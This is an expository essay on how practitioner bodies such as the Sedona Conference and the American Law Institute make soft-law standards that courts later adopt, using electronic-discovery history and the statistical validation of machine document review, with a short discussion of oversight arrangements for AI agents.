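# Practitioner Consensus Bodies and Soft-Law Standards for AI Conduct

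## Practitioner bodies, soft law and consensus

A practitioner consensus body is a private organisation in which people who work in a field draft and approve guidance for that field by an agreed procedure. Its guidance binds nobody when it is published, but courts, legislatures and regulators often take it up later. In *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.* (2008), a commercial dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, Creative Pipe gave its opponent 165 electronic documents before trial and later claimed they were privileged, meaning that it could lawfully have withheld them, as a party may withhold letters to its lawyer. Whether it had lost the privilege depended largely on how carefully it had searched its files before handing them over. The court held that Creative Pipe had not shown reasonable care, because it had not named the keywords it used or the qualifications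 of whoever chose them, and had no evidence that anyone had tested the results. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm added that compliance with the search guidance of the Sedona Conference, a private institute of lawyers and judges, "will go a long way towards convincing the court" that a search was reasonable. The conference had published that guidance in its own journal the year before, and no legislature had enacted it.

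### Soft law, hard law and consensus

Hard law consists of statutes, regulations, court rules and binding precedent. Soft law sets substantive expectations of conduct that no government directly enforces. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, uses nearly the same definition and identifies the lack of enforcement as soft law's main weakness, because a programme works only if the people meant to follow it have their own reasons to do so. Practitioner bodies are one source of soft law among several. Governments wrote more than a third of the 634 AI soft-law programmes that Arizona State University counted, and Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* gives prominent examples from international organisations, such as the OECD's AI principles.

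The line between soft and hard law depends on enforcement, not content, so a text can cross it without any change in wording. A legislature may copy it into a statute, or a regulator may make it binding by naming it. A judge may also rely on a text that is still soft law, as Grimm did. Lawyers call such a text persuasive authority, meaning that a court may follow it but need not. A judge must follow binding precedent, such as a ruling on the same point by a higher court in the same system. Diane Wood (2026), director of the American Law Institute (ALI), wrote to two United States senators that the ALI's texts "do not displace controlling statutes and precedents" any more than a treatise or a law review article does. Wood is right about their formal status, but that status is a poor guide to how much they can matter in practice. A litigant who has to prove that it acted reasonably needs some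 standard of reasonableness, and once a judge names one in a published opinion, later litigants know which one to consult.

Consensus is general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, reached by a set procedure that addresses objections. A committee that outvotes a minority without answering its objections has therefore not reached consensus. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses the term this way in a circular to federal agencies, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, revised in 2016. Under the circular, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating its decisions, give people notice and time to object, and hear procedural appeals. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits the organisations that write American standards, has a somewhat stricter definition. LIA's *Z136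 Consensus Process*, a guide from one American standards developer, quotes it as requiring substantial agreement among "directly and materially affected parties", by more than a simple majority, after an effort to resolve every objection.

Both formulas identify whose agreement counts only in general terms, as affected or interested parties. Each body decides the specifics when it chooses whom to admit and who gets a vote, and the main types of body have chosen differently.

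### Three kinds of body

Richard Braman, an antitrust lawyer from Minneapolis, founded the Sedona Conference in 1997 as a series of small retreats in the Arizona desert. According to Withers (2020), in *The Sedona Conference and Its Impact on E-Discovery*, Braman limited each retreat to forty-five people, told lawyers to set aside their role as advocates, and forbade anyone to quote another participant outside the room. This is an insider's account from a small circle, since Kenneth Withers was a staff member for many years and Judge Grimm co-edited the book. By 2001 participants wanted the retreats to produce more than good conversation, and in 2002 Braman set up the first of the working groups that now write the organisation's guidance. By 2020 the groups had more than 1,600 members, including lawyers who usually sue, lawyers who usually defend, government and in-house counsel, and technical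 specialists, with judges also taking part. Anyone may join, according to The Sedona Conference's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though the organisation invites the first core members of each group to get a range of viewpoints. To limit sponsors' influence, it accepts no more than $10,000 a year from any one of them. The groups typically produce commentaries, which are short sets of principles with explanations, written for judges and practising lawyers and free to read online. The best known is The Sedona Conference's *The Sedona Principles, Third Edition* (2017), on electronic documents in litigation, which the federal trial court in Philadelphia features on its website.

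The ALI is older, larger and harder to get into. Judges, practising lawyers and law professors founded it in 1923. Wood puts its membership at 4,768, all chosen for professional distinction, with a governing Council of 65. It is funded by publishing, teaching, dues, investments and members' gifts, and refuses money from corporations, interest groups and governments. Its characteristic product is the Restatement, which sets out the law as it stands or as a court might appropriately state it, in numbered rules with comments. Where there is little case law to restate, the institute may instead publish a Principles project, which recommends rules or best practices. Legal scholars draft the texts, and the Council and the membership must each approve them. Restatements are written mainly for courts, while the model statutes the institute helps produce, such as the Model Penal Code, are meant mainly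 for legislatures.

Standards committees belong to engineering. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which began work in Geneva in 1947, are national standards bodies, one for each country. The IEEE, a professional society formed in 1963 by the merger of two American engineering institutes, draws on individual engineers and companies. In Europe, the paired organisations CEN and CENELEC, which date from 1961 and 1973, bring together the national bodies of 34 countries and write some of their standards at the request of the European Commission. These committees produce technical standards, which specify how a product, process or management system should be made or run. ISO and its electrical counterpart published one for AI in 2023, numbered 42001, which Pasqua describes as the first international standard for AI management systems. It covers how an organisation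 governs its use of AI, so a firm can follow it whatever model it runs. Technical standards are read by the firms that make or buy what the standards cover, the auditors who check those firms, and regulators. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use such standards instead of writing their own unless doing so would be illegal or impractical.

All three kinds of body run largely on volunteers, but they handle the volunteers' interests differently. Sedona includes someone from every major interested group on each drafting team. The ALI asks its members to set aside their clients' interests entirely, and it invites organised interests to send liaisons, who may comment on drafts but not vote. A standards committee assumes that a participant from a manufacturer will have the manufacturer's interests in mind, and relies on the mix of seats to prevent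 any one side from dominating.

These bodies also handle disagreement differently. When a Sedona group cannot agree on a principle, it may instead write guidelines or best practices on how to approach the issue, and it occasionally withdraws the final commentary altogether. The ALI is more willing to publish despite dissent, if the comments describe the opposing view and the contrary authority. A standards committee must give objectors a fair hearing and let them appeal on procedural grounds. Disagreement is therefore likely to result in cautious wording or no text at all from Sedona, and in a recorded opposing view in a Restatement. A judge who wants to know how contested a rule is will probably learn more from the Restatement.

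### The edges of the definition

Several other kinds of institution produce documents that resemble those of practitioner bodies. A trade association represents firms on one side of a market and advances their interests, whereas a field of work normally includes people on several sides, such as buyers and sellers or plaintiffs and defendants. A government agency acts with public authority even when it only makes recommendations. An advisory committee writes a draft, but someone else decides what to do with it and usually chooses the members too. The expert group that wrote the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI was an advisory committee, and Pasqua traces requirements of the EU's later AI Act back to its work, so such committees can be influential. A company can adopt its own policy, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, without outside agreement and rewrite it at any time.

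Some organisations do not fit neatly into these categories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce, but much of its work is bringing industry together. In a long footnote to the Maryland federal district court's opinion, Judge Grimm described a NIST project that tested methods of searching legal documents and was open to academics, law firms, corporate counsel and vendors. He observed that best practices from the project would support a party's claim to have searched reasonably. NIST falls outside the definition because a government agency runs the process and puts its name to the outcome, but Grimm was ready to use its findings in much the same way as Sedona's. The distinction between private and public authorship may therefore matter less to how soft law gains force than the quality of the work. It matters more to who controls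 the drafting and who can be voted out of office if it goes badly.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, fails on a different point, because all its members develop advanced AI models. It is private, and people who know the technology well write its publications, but the businesses that deploy the models, the people whose data or money the models handle, and the lawyers who will handle disputes over damage have no seat. Agreement among developers is useful because it shows what those firms consider feasible, but it cannot show that anyone else finds the result acceptable. It would not count as consensus under the OMB's requirement of balance, so for present purposes the forum is a trade association with unusual technical expertise.

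The American Bar Association (ABA) qualifies as a practitioner consensus body, with reservations. It is a voluntary association of lawyers whose delegates debate and adopt model rules of professional conduct. The model rules are not binding in themselves, but state courts, which license lawyers, adopt them with local changes, and a lawyer who breaks the state's version can lose the right to practise. Few routes from soft law to hard law are as direct. However, the rules govern lawyers' dealings with clients, and clients as such have no vote on them. The ABA also represents its members' interests in other settings. For example, one of its sections sent a liaison to the ALI's recent copyright project, on the same footing as the recording industry's association. The same organisation can therefore be a practitioner consensus body in one setting and an interest group in another, which suggests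 applying the definition to the process behind a particular text rather than to the organisation.

The OMB circular's definition of a standard excludes "professional standards of personal conduct", such as the ABA's rules, and institutional codes of ethics. Guidance for professionals and specifications for products have thus been developed in separate institutions by different people. Supervising an AI agent involves both, because the product needs a stop button and the professional using it needs to know when to press it.

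### AI agents and the two questions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as sending email, running code or buying goods. A chatbot asked to replace a broken dishwasher would only list suggestions, but an agent could find the old machine's measurements in a saved receipt, compare prices, order a new one with the owner's card and email a fitter to agree a date.

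Agent oversight means the arrangements people use to authorise, watch, record, correct and stop what an AI agent does. In the dishwasher example, the owner authorises the agent by giving it access to the mailbox and a spending limit. A notice before payment lets the owner watch, and a log records the sites the agent visited and the messages it sent. The owner corrects the agent by choosing a different dishwasher, and stops it by halting the order partway through. These arrangements have no obviously right settings, so someone has to decide how much the agent can spend without asking, how long to keep the log, and who bears the loss if the machine does not fit. Getting the same decisions wrong does more damage in a hospital or a bank.

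These questions concern reasonable conduct in a new line of work, and practitioner bodies regularly address questions of that kind. The first inquiry below is how private guidance has acquired legal force and where that process has failed, with evidence from court opinions, statutes and regulations. The second is whether a similar process can set workable norms for overseeing AI agents. This has to be argued by analogy, because courts have not yet had decades to accept or ignore such norms.

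Speed is one reason to doubt the analogy. Writers on soft law, including Brookings' two contributors, praise it as more flexible and adaptable than regulation, but a Sedona commentary takes at least eighteen months, by Withers' account, and the ALI spent a decade on its copyright Restatement. The Sedona Conference launched a working group on AI in January 2025. The group was to coordinate the other groups' work on AI and develop its own principles, according to WilmerHale's *The Sedona Conference Working Group 13 on Artificial Intelligence and the Law*. More than 135 judges, lawyers, technologists and others attended its meeting that September, where a survey confirmed that they had no common definition of "AI", as National Law Review's *The Sedona Conference Working Group 13 Contemplates Potential Legal Reform* (2025) reported. Some attendees also warned against setting rigid rules for courts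 while the technology was changing so fast.

The early history of the same organisation is somewhat encouraging. Its first working group began in October 2002 with about thirty people in Phoenix, when there was very little case law on electronic evidence. Withers recalls that drafting went faster then than now, partly because the group was small and partly because plaintiffs and defendants had not yet formed opposing camps. If that explanation is correct, a consensus body can agree on standards most easily early on, before the parties know which rule will favour them. It is uncertain whether AI agents are still at that stage, because the firms that build them already have a good deal of money at stake in which rules are adopted.

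## Best practice: the Sedona Conference and electronic discovery

In American civil litigation, each side can make the other hand over relevant records before trial, a process called discovery. Discovery depends on a duty of preservation, which requires a party that expects a lawsuit to keep the records likely to matter in it. For most of the twentieth century, companies met both duties with filing cabinets and photocopiers. By 2002 much of the evidence was in email, and companies copied their email servers onto backup tapes to rebuild the system after a fire or a crash. A backup tape held whatever was on the server at one moment, often without an index, and many companies recorded over their tapes within weeks. Anyone who wanted one employee's messages from a tape had to pay technicians to restore it first.

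Lawyers disagreed about whether a company that expected a lawsuit had to stop reusing its backup tapes, who should pay to restore them, and what a judge should do if they no longer existed. They also disagreed about metadata, the data a computer keeps about a file, such as its author and the date of its last change, most of which is missing from a printed copy. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal courts, did little to settle these disagreements. Judges could read the rules' definition of a document to include email on backup tapes, but the duty to preserve evidence came almost entirely from case law, which was inconsistent. Discovery disputes rarely reach the appeals courts that could resolve the inconsistencies.

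In *Proposed national e-discovery standards and the Sedona principles*, Thomas Allman also warned about local rules. The federal trial court in Delaware had told litigants to appoint a "retention coordinator" to look after discoverable data. If each of the more than 90 federal districts made its own rules, a company with cases in several of them could face conflicting duties. Allman was general counsel of the chemical company BASF until 2004 and later helped edit Sedona's guidance, so his view is informed but reflects the corporate side of litigation.

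The Sedona Conference's first working group met in Phoenix in October 2002. Its members doubted that rules made for paper would work for electronic records, and that individual court decisions would produce guidance quickly, so they set out to write guidance themselves.

### How a Sedona text is made

The Phoenix group, now called Working Group 1, has since put its procedure in writing. A topic goes first to a brainstorming group, which considers whether Sedona should publish anything on it. The Sedona Conference's *WG1 Brainstorming Team Leader Guidelines* allow the group to recommend dropping the topic. If the topic goes forward, a drafting team takes over, with a charter that sets its scope. The steering committee, which runs the working group, appoints liaisons to follow the team's progress.

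The team's leaders have considerable control over the tone of the work. The Sedona Conference's *Guidelines for Drafting Team Leaders* (2020) makes them responsible for deadlines and for keeping members working towards agreement, and requires them to tell the liaisons about anyone unwilling to do so productively. They must also keep each new text consistent with Sedona's earlier publications, especially *The Sedona Principles*, the fourteen short statements on electronic discovery that began in Phoenix.

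The draft then goes to the whole working group, whose members send written comments and debate it at meetings and online. This can take several rounds. Once the members broadly agree, the conference publishes a "public comment version" on its website for anyone to respond to. The Sedona Conference says this stage takes roughly six to twelve months, although the comment period for the third edition of the Principles lasted only three months, from the end of March to the end of June 2017. The drafters consider the comments and revise the text, and the steering committee reviews the result before it becomes final. For the third edition, the drafters also published a letter summarising and answering the comments.

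Judges help draft the publications as "judicial participants", so the drafters learn early what a court would find useful. A judge may later hear a litigant rely on a text that the judge helped write, so each publication carries a disclaimer that it represents the consensus of the working group and not necessarily the views of any participant.

In the preface to the third edition, The Sedona Conference describes consensus as a series of compromises that members were "willing to live with" as general statements, even if they might argue for something else in a particular case. A lawyer can accept a principle in the working group and later oppose it in court. This makes agreement much easier to reach, but it also makes a Sedona principle better evidence of what its drafters could tolerate than of what they believe.

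When the conference replaces or abandons a draft, it marks the old version. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Defense of Process* (2016), a set of thirteen principles on how a party can justify its search for documents, reached public comment after five years of discussion. The draft now carries a notice on its front page that it no longer reflects the conference's consensus and "should not be cited". Sedona has good reason to be strict, because judges sometimes cite drafts before the final version is published, and a later notice cannot undo those citations. Federal courts were citing the first draft of the Principles by May 2003, two months after the working group released it.

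### From Phoenix to the third edition

The best-known early citation came in a discrimination case. Laura Zubulake, who had been an equities trader at the bank UBS, sued it in New York and said the proof was in her colleagues' emails. In July 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin ordered the two sides to share the cost of restoring some of the bank's backup tapes. During the restoration they discovered that six tapes and part of a seventh were missing. Zubulake asked for an adverse inference instruction, which often decides a case. In such an instruction, the judge tells the jury that it may assume the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it.

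Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, first had to decide what UBS should have kept. She reasoned that a duty to save every email and backup tape would cripple large corporations, which are nearly always involved in some lawsuit, and concluded that a party need not normally preserve all its backup tapes. In a footnote to that conclusion, she cited a comment in the Sedona draft, then seven months old. She added her own exception that a company able to identify the tapes holding the files of the "key players" in a dispute must keep them unless the same information is available elsewhere. UBS had failed to keep such tapes.

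Scheindlin had to follow the Second Circuit on the bank's state of mind. That court, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial judges in New York, had held in 2002 that ordinary negligence was enough for an adverse inference. She found UBS at least negligent but refused to give the adverse inference instruction, because Zubulake could not show that the missing emails would have helped her. UBS did have to pay for four witnesses to be questioned again. The opinion is a fair illustration of what persuasive authority can do. Scheindlin used the Sedona draft as support on an open question, went beyond it where she thought the facts required, and followed binding precedent on culpability, where Sedona was about to take the opposite view. Her reasoning on backup tapes would probably have held up without the footnote.

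The working group published the first edition in final form in January 2004, fifteen months after its first meeting. Meanwhile the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, was preparing amendments on the same subject. It held three public hearings, heard 74 witnesses and received 180 written submissions. The Supreme Court adopted the amendments in April 2006, and they took effect on 1 December. They required the parties to discuss electronic records at an early planning conference and let them set aside sources that were "not reasonably accessible" unless a judge found good cause to search them. They also gave parties a procedure for reclaiming privileged documents handed over by mistake, and some protection from sanctions for losing data innocently.

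Much of this resembled the Principles. Allman judged the committee's main proposals "generally" consistent with them. In the third edition, The Sedona Conference credits Principle 3, on early discussion between the parties, with a significant role in the new duty to confer, but it also cautions that the overlap between the Principles and the rules "does not necessarily reflect cause and effect". This caution is sensible because, by Allman's account, the committee had worked on its proposals for more than five years when it released them for comment, so it had begun well before the Phoenix meeting. Lawyers who dealt with the same tapes and opponents could easily have reached the same ideas separately, and some may have talked to both bodies.

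Sedona then had to decide whether to revise its own text. Thomas Allman recalls in *The Sedona Principles (Second Edition)* that, at the working group's annual meeting in November 2006, some members argued strongly against any change. Others wanted to change as little as possible and explain the new rules in the commentary, and their view prevailed. The second edition appeared in June 2007 with substantive changes to four of the fourteen principles.

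The third edition took seven years, compared with a little over a year for the first. A drafting team formed in 2010 presented a draft the next year, but the effort stalled for lack of consensus. A new team began in 2013 and showed the members a full draft at a 2015 meeting in Texas, where, by the conference's own account, "nothing close to consensus emerged". By September 2016 the members had settled everything except part of one comment, which divided lawyers who usually took opposite sides in large lawsuits. The steering committee agreed on wording in January 2017, and the final version came out that October. These dates fit well with Withers's recollection that drafting went faster before the camps had formed.

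The rules changed again in December 2015, while the third edition was still in draft. The amendments limited discovery to what is proportional to the needs of a case, rewrote the rule on lost electronic evidence, and made the parties share the court's responsibility for keeping litigation quick and inexpensive. Sedona had campaigned since 2008 for lawyers to cooperate in discovery, through a *Cooperation Proclamation* that more than 215 judges have endorsed. It claims to have contributed to the change on shared responsibility. Its campaign may well have helped, but the passage it quotes from the rule-makers' explanatory note praises cooperation without mentioning Sedona.

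### Sanctions, costs and metadata

Three of the principles that changed in 2007 allow a closer comparison with the rules, because their wording shows who took a position first.

In its first edition, Principle 14 recommended that judges consider sanctions for lost evidence only when a party had intentionally or recklessly failed to preserve and produce it. This contradicted the Second Circuit's negligence standard, and in effect sided with courts elsewhere that already required more than negligence. In 2006, for example, a federal trial court in Louisiana followed precedent from its own appeal court and required fraudulent intent. The rule-makers chose a middle course that year, protecting a party that lost data through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. Allman considered this less forgiving than Sedona's standard. In 2007 the working group gave way and deleted its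 definition, leaving only a reference to "culpable" failure. Judges would define that word by local law, which in New York included negligence.

The 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) went much further. A judge may now impose the most severe sanctions for lost electronic evidence only after finding that a party intended to deprive its opponent of it. If the loss was unintentional but did some harm, the judge may order only measures to repair that harm. Recklessness is no longer enough for the most severe sanctions, so the rule is more lenient to the party that lost the data than even Sedona's first edition. Sedona's third edition adopted the same test of intent two years later. The Sedona Conference describes the amended rule as closer to positions the working group has "historically" taken, which is true of its 2004 position but leaves out its 2007 one. Sedona led at first, then retreated to accommodate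 one rule and later adopted the language of another. Its early example may have influenced the rule-makers, but the reason they gave was that the appeal courts' conflicting standards had driven litigants to spend too much effort and money on preservation, a problem that would have existed without Sedona.

The third edition and Rule 37(e) still differ in one small way. If an executive tries to destroy emails but a copy turns up on a server, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction because nothing has been permanently lost. The third edition would let a judge punish this "incompetent spoliator", for instance with a fine.

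On costs, Sedona followed the Advisory Committee. Under the original Principle 13, a party that wanted data its opponent could not readily reach "should" pay for retrieving it. The committee declined to make that shift mandatory, and the second edition changed "should" to "may". Allman, an editor of that edition, attributes the new wording to the committee's decision. Sedona's commentary still allowed a judge to shift costs because of sheer volume, even if the data were easy to reach, and to count lawyers' time spent reviewing documents as well as technicians' fees. The 2015 amendments then gave judges express power to divide the expense of discovery, with an official note that this should not become common practice. In line with that note, the third edition's Principle 13 ordinarily requires the party that holds the data to pay.

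Metadata was a different case because the rule-makers largely left it alone. In 2004 the working group stated that a party had no obligation to preserve or produce metadata unless it was material to the dispute or an agreement or court order required it. A federal court in Kansas cited this position in 2005 as part of an emerging presumption against producing metadata, and one in Kentucky cited it on 18 December 2006. The 2006 amendments required only that a party produce files as it ordinarily kept them or in a "reasonably usable" form. They stated no preference on metadata, though an official note warned against removing the ability to search.

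The second edition reversed the presumption. After what Allman calls a lengthy and spirited discussion, the group wrote that production should take account of the need for metadata, so that the receiving party would have the same ability to search the files as the producing party. As part of the compromise, the group left Principle 9, which limits access to deleted and hidden data, unchanged. Sedona led on this subject, first against metadata and then for it, although the new principle also borrowed the language of the amended rule. At its autumn 2006 meeting, the working group had agreed to revise Principle 12, so the Kentucky court was relying on a text that the drafters had already decided to replace. In the third edition, the drafters softened the new version too, dropping the promise of equal ability to search because they considered it impractical.

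### Whether the 2006 amendments worked

None of this shows that the rules, or the Principles they resembled, improved litigation. *The Effectiveness of the 2006 Rules Amendments* (Lee, 2010) reviews the evidence available after three years. Emery Lee, a senior researcher at the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, prepared the paper for a panel at a Sedona meeting. The rule-makers had wanted to guide litigants and judges, prevent a patchwork of local rules, and above all make the parties address electronic discovery problems early.

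Lawyers made some progress in addressing electronic discovery early. The center surveyed lawyers in civil cases that closed at the end of 2008, about a third of which had begun before the amendments took effect. In cases with a request for electronic records, the share of plaintiffs' lawyers who had discussed the subject at the planning conference rose from 46.6 to 54.9 percent after the change, and the share of defence lawyers rose from 41.7 to 53.8 percent. Nearly half of the lawyers on each side still did not have the discussion that the rules envisaged.

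Lee found no sign that discussing electronic records prevented disputes over them. Plaintiffs' lawyers reported such disputes in 31.3 percent of the cases where the parties had discussed the records and in 21 percent of those where they had not. For defence lawyers, the figures were 29.7 and 9.9 percent. Lee's most plausible explanation is that lawyers raise the subject when they already expect trouble. But in a separate survey by the law firm Fulbright & Jaworski, the share of respondents reporting that an electronic discovery issue had come before a judge or other tribunal at least occasionally fell from 58 percent in 2006 to a third by 2008. The firm partly credited the amendments but had not asked its respondents why the figure fell.

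Lawyers' opinions depended heavily on whom they represented. Three legal associations asked their members whether the amendments provided for efficient and cost-effective discovery. Among members of the American Bar Association's litigation section, a third of plaintiffs' lawyers said they did most of the time, compared with 6.4 percent of defence lawyers. Nearly half of the defence lawyers said no. In every group, roughly half chose "some of the time". In 2007, 35 percent of in-house lawyers at companies with revenue above $1 billion found federal litigation harder to handle under the new rules, compared with 2 percent at companies with revenue below $100 million.

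Lee concluded that it was too soon for a general verdict and that the effort to secure early attention had been "at least a limited success". That seems about right. The center's survey covered only cases that had ended by 2008, so it probably missed some of the longest and most contentious ones filed under the new rules, and nobody had a comparison group. Even a better result would have been evidence only for the amendments, since no study separated their effect from that of the Principles.

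### Whether the Principles favour data holders

Critics of Sedona mainly complain that its guidance suits the parties with the most data, usually corporate defendants. Their complaint centres on Principles 6 and 7. Under Principle 6, the party that holds the records is best placed to choose how to preserve and produce them. Under Principle 7, an opponent who asks a judge to order more must prove that the holder's efforts were inadequate. The commentary in the third edition adds that, without specific evidence of a material failure, the opponent should not normally get "discovery on discovery" (information about how the holder searched).

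Suppose an employee sues a company for discrimination and receives surprisingly few emails. To challenge the search, the employee needs evidence that it was deficient, but the company holds most of that evidence. The principles formally apply to both sides equally, but the employee may have one phone to search while the company has thousands of accounts. Judges have relied on Principle 6 many times, including in disputes over the software companies use to sort documents.

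Critics could also point to the personnel. While an editor of the second edition, Allman co-chaired the electronic discovery committee of Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate and defence interests in debates over court rules. Allman disclosed this in the first footnote of the article on that edition. The connection does not prove that the text is biased, and the article openly describes changes that went against large companies. The first edition is stronger evidence of bias, because the working group's initial positions on sanctions, costs and metadata all favoured whoever held the data.

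The sharpest complaint was about the 2016 draft on defence of process, whose third principle restated Principle 6. In *E-Discovery* (2016), a lawyer at the plaintiffs' firm Searcy Law described the draft as an instruction book for justifying whatever a producing party had done. The lawyer asked why the two sides should not choose the method together, and objected to a standard under which a search need not be "even the best available". The lawyer praised most of Sedona's work but worried about this draft because Sedona's name "goes a long way with judges".

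Sedona's defenders can first argue on the merits that the holder is better placed to choose a search method than the requesting party or a judge, who would often be guessing. The holder knows its own systems, pays for the search, and faces sanctions if the search goes wrong. Its lawyer must also sign the response, certifying that the effort was reasonable. The commentary encourages both sides to agree on a method and tells the holder to consider what the other side knows, for example when a former employee understands the company's computers. It also bars the holder from demanding search terms from its opponent and then using a refusal to excuse its own poor terms.

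Judges have also used the Principles against large data holders. In 2007 a federal court in Florida judged a drug company's conduct by the second edition and found that the company had claimed to follow the Principles while doing the opposite. The next year, Judge Grimm similarly used Sedona's search guidance against Creative Pipe. Zach Warren (2017), in *Sedona Conference Releases Finalized Third Edition of the Sedona Principles*, called the Principles perhaps the most often-cited guidelines on electronic discovery outside the rules themselves. Guidance cited that widely would be hard to reserve for one side's use.

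The other part of the reply is that plaintiffs' lawyers and a judge helped write the text. William Butterfield, a plaintiffs' lawyer, led the team that drafted the third edition and chaired the steering committee until his death in December 2016. Judge Andrew Peck took part in the drafting. Anyone can join the working group or comment on a public draft, as Searcy Law's lawyer in effect did. Plaintiffs' lawyers also had real influence. The last dispute over the third edition concerned Comment 6.b, on how far a holder may proceed without interference, and the text was held until the two sides had settled it.

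These safeguards are incomplete. Open membership does not guarantee that each side has equal numbers or equal time for unpaid drafting. A tribute to Butterfield in the third edition calls his standing in the field "unique among plaintiffs' lawyers" and adds that it required "very, very thick skin", which suggests that the two sides were not on an equal footing. The founding group may have been narrower still. According to the same tribute, Richard Braman set out to recruit members from more varied backgrounds after the first public draft. The early harmony that Withers recalls may be partly because too few of those present had reason to object.

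The consensus requirement then makes early choices hard to undo. Plaintiffs' lawyers could hold up a new comment on Principle 6, but they could not remove the principle unless data holders agreed, and its substance has survived every edition. Later drafting teams also start from it, because new publications must be consistent with existing ones. Sedona changed direction on sanctions, costs and metadata in 2007, but only after the Advisory Committee, which did not need Sedona's consensus, had held hearings and adopted its own rules.

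## Validation: how lawyers learned to check machine document review

Sedona's Principle 6 lets the party that holds the records choose how to search them, and by 2011 some parties were choosing technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding. The party's lawyers label example documents, and the software learns from them to sort documents by how likely they are to be relevant to the other side's request. An email spam filter works in much the same way. The lawyers are still responsible for the result, although they read only a fraction of the collection and mostly do not know how the software scores documents. They therefore had to work out how to supervise a learning system well before AI agents were in use.

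Sedona called the near-perfect accuracy of manual review a "myth" in its 2007 search guidance, which Judge Grimm applied to Creative Pipe, but left open whether automated methods did better. Researchers and judges largely answered that question over the next decade.

### Training, ranking and sampling

In February 2012 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in the federal trial court in Manhattan, approved machine document review in what appears to be the first court opinion to do so. The case was *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, in which five women accused the public relations firm MSL and its parent company of sex discrimination. MSL had about three million emails to search, and Peck (2012) set out the steps of the review in some detail.

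Senior lawyers for MSL began by labelling a random sample of 2,399 emails as relevant or irrelevant. They added the top fifty results from each of several keyword searches, and about 4,000 more documents found with the plaintiffs' keywords. These examples formed the seed set, from which the software learned what relevant documents had in common. It then gave each document a score from 0 to 100. In each of seven more rounds, the lawyers would check at least 500 documents, and the software would adjust its scores based on their corrections.

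The next step was to choose a cut-off score below which nobody would read the documents. MSL proposed to review only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked lower. As a final check, MSL would look for relevant documents in another random sample of 2,399, this time drawn from those the software had discarded.

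### What a sample can show

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents. The software selects 100,000, lawyers read them all, and 80,000 prove relevant. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant, here 80 percent. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the software selected. It is harder to work out because nobody has read the 900,000 discarded documents, so the lawyers check a random sample of 2,400 of them and find 24 relevant ones. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is therefore about 1 percent, or about 9,000 documents. Adding the 80,000 already found gives about 89,000 relevant documents in the collection, so recall is 80,000 divided by 89,000, or just under 90 percent.

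Another random sample would have produced a slightly different count. The standard error of the elusion estimate is the square root of 0.01 × 0.99 / 2,400, or about 0.2 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4 percent. That means roughly 5,400 to 12,600 relevant documents were missed, and recall is between about 86 and 94 percent.

Samples of about 2,400 documents are common because of a standard formula. To estimate a share to within two percentage points at 95 percent confidence, in the worst case where the true share is one half, a lawyer needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or 2,401 documents, and slightly fewer after adjusting for the size of the collection. The protocol attached to Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.*, a dispute between two mining companies, gives 2,395 for a collection of one million. MSL needed 2,399 for three million, so checking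 a larger collection takes little extra work.

The two-point margin applies to the share being sampled, however, not to recall. If the software had found 9,000 relevant documents instead of 80,000, the same 24 in the sample would put recall at about 50 percent, with an interval of roughly 42 to 62 percent. When relevant documents are rare, recall can therefore be low even if the elusion rate is low.

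The sample also doesn't show whether the missing documents were the important ones. If ten decisive emails were among the 900,000, a sample of 2,400 would have less than a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Peck noted that one "hot" document in the final sample might require MSL to retrain the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. The estimate also depends on how accurately the reviewer labels the sample. A reviewer who overlooked a third of the relevant documents would report 24 instead of 36 and overestimate recall by about four percentage points.

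Recall does not account for documents outside the collection. In the first phase of *Da Silva Moore*, Peck left out the emails of seven male colleagues whose work the plaintiffs wanted to compare with their own, and those of MSL's chief executive in France. Even a review with perfect recall would have missed any relevant messages in those mailboxes, unless copies were in a mailbox that was collected.

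### The case against reading everything

Lawyers trusted manual review partly because they had never measured it. Keyword searching had already performed poorly in a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron. Searchers who believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents had found 20 percent on average. The comparison that most influenced the courts came from the Text Retrieval Conference, the NIST project that Grimm had described in 2008.

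*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used data from the project's 2009 exercise, in which eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron in response to document requests from an invented lawsuit. Maura Grossman, then a lawyer at a New York firm, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, examined five searches by two of the teams, from the company H5 and the University of Waterloo. These teams read on average 1.9 percent of the collection for each request. Law students or professional reviewers had labelled about 7,000 documents for each request, and Grossman and Cormack used these labels to estimate how well the same people would have done reviewing the whole collection by hand. The teams could appeal against the reviewers' labels to a senior lawyer, and Grossman and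 Cormack scored both the teams' searches and the manual review against the corrected labels.

The two teams averaged 76.7 percent recall and 84.7 percent precision, while the manual reviewers averaged 59.3 and 31.7 percent. The gap in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the gap in recall was not statistically significant. On one request, about fantasy football and gambling, the two approaches did equally well.

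Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that the reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged only 4 percent open to reasonable disagreement. About two thirds were relevant on any reading. One was a message from an employee who expected to be shredding until 11 a.m. A professional reviewer had marked it irrelevant to a request about destroying documents.

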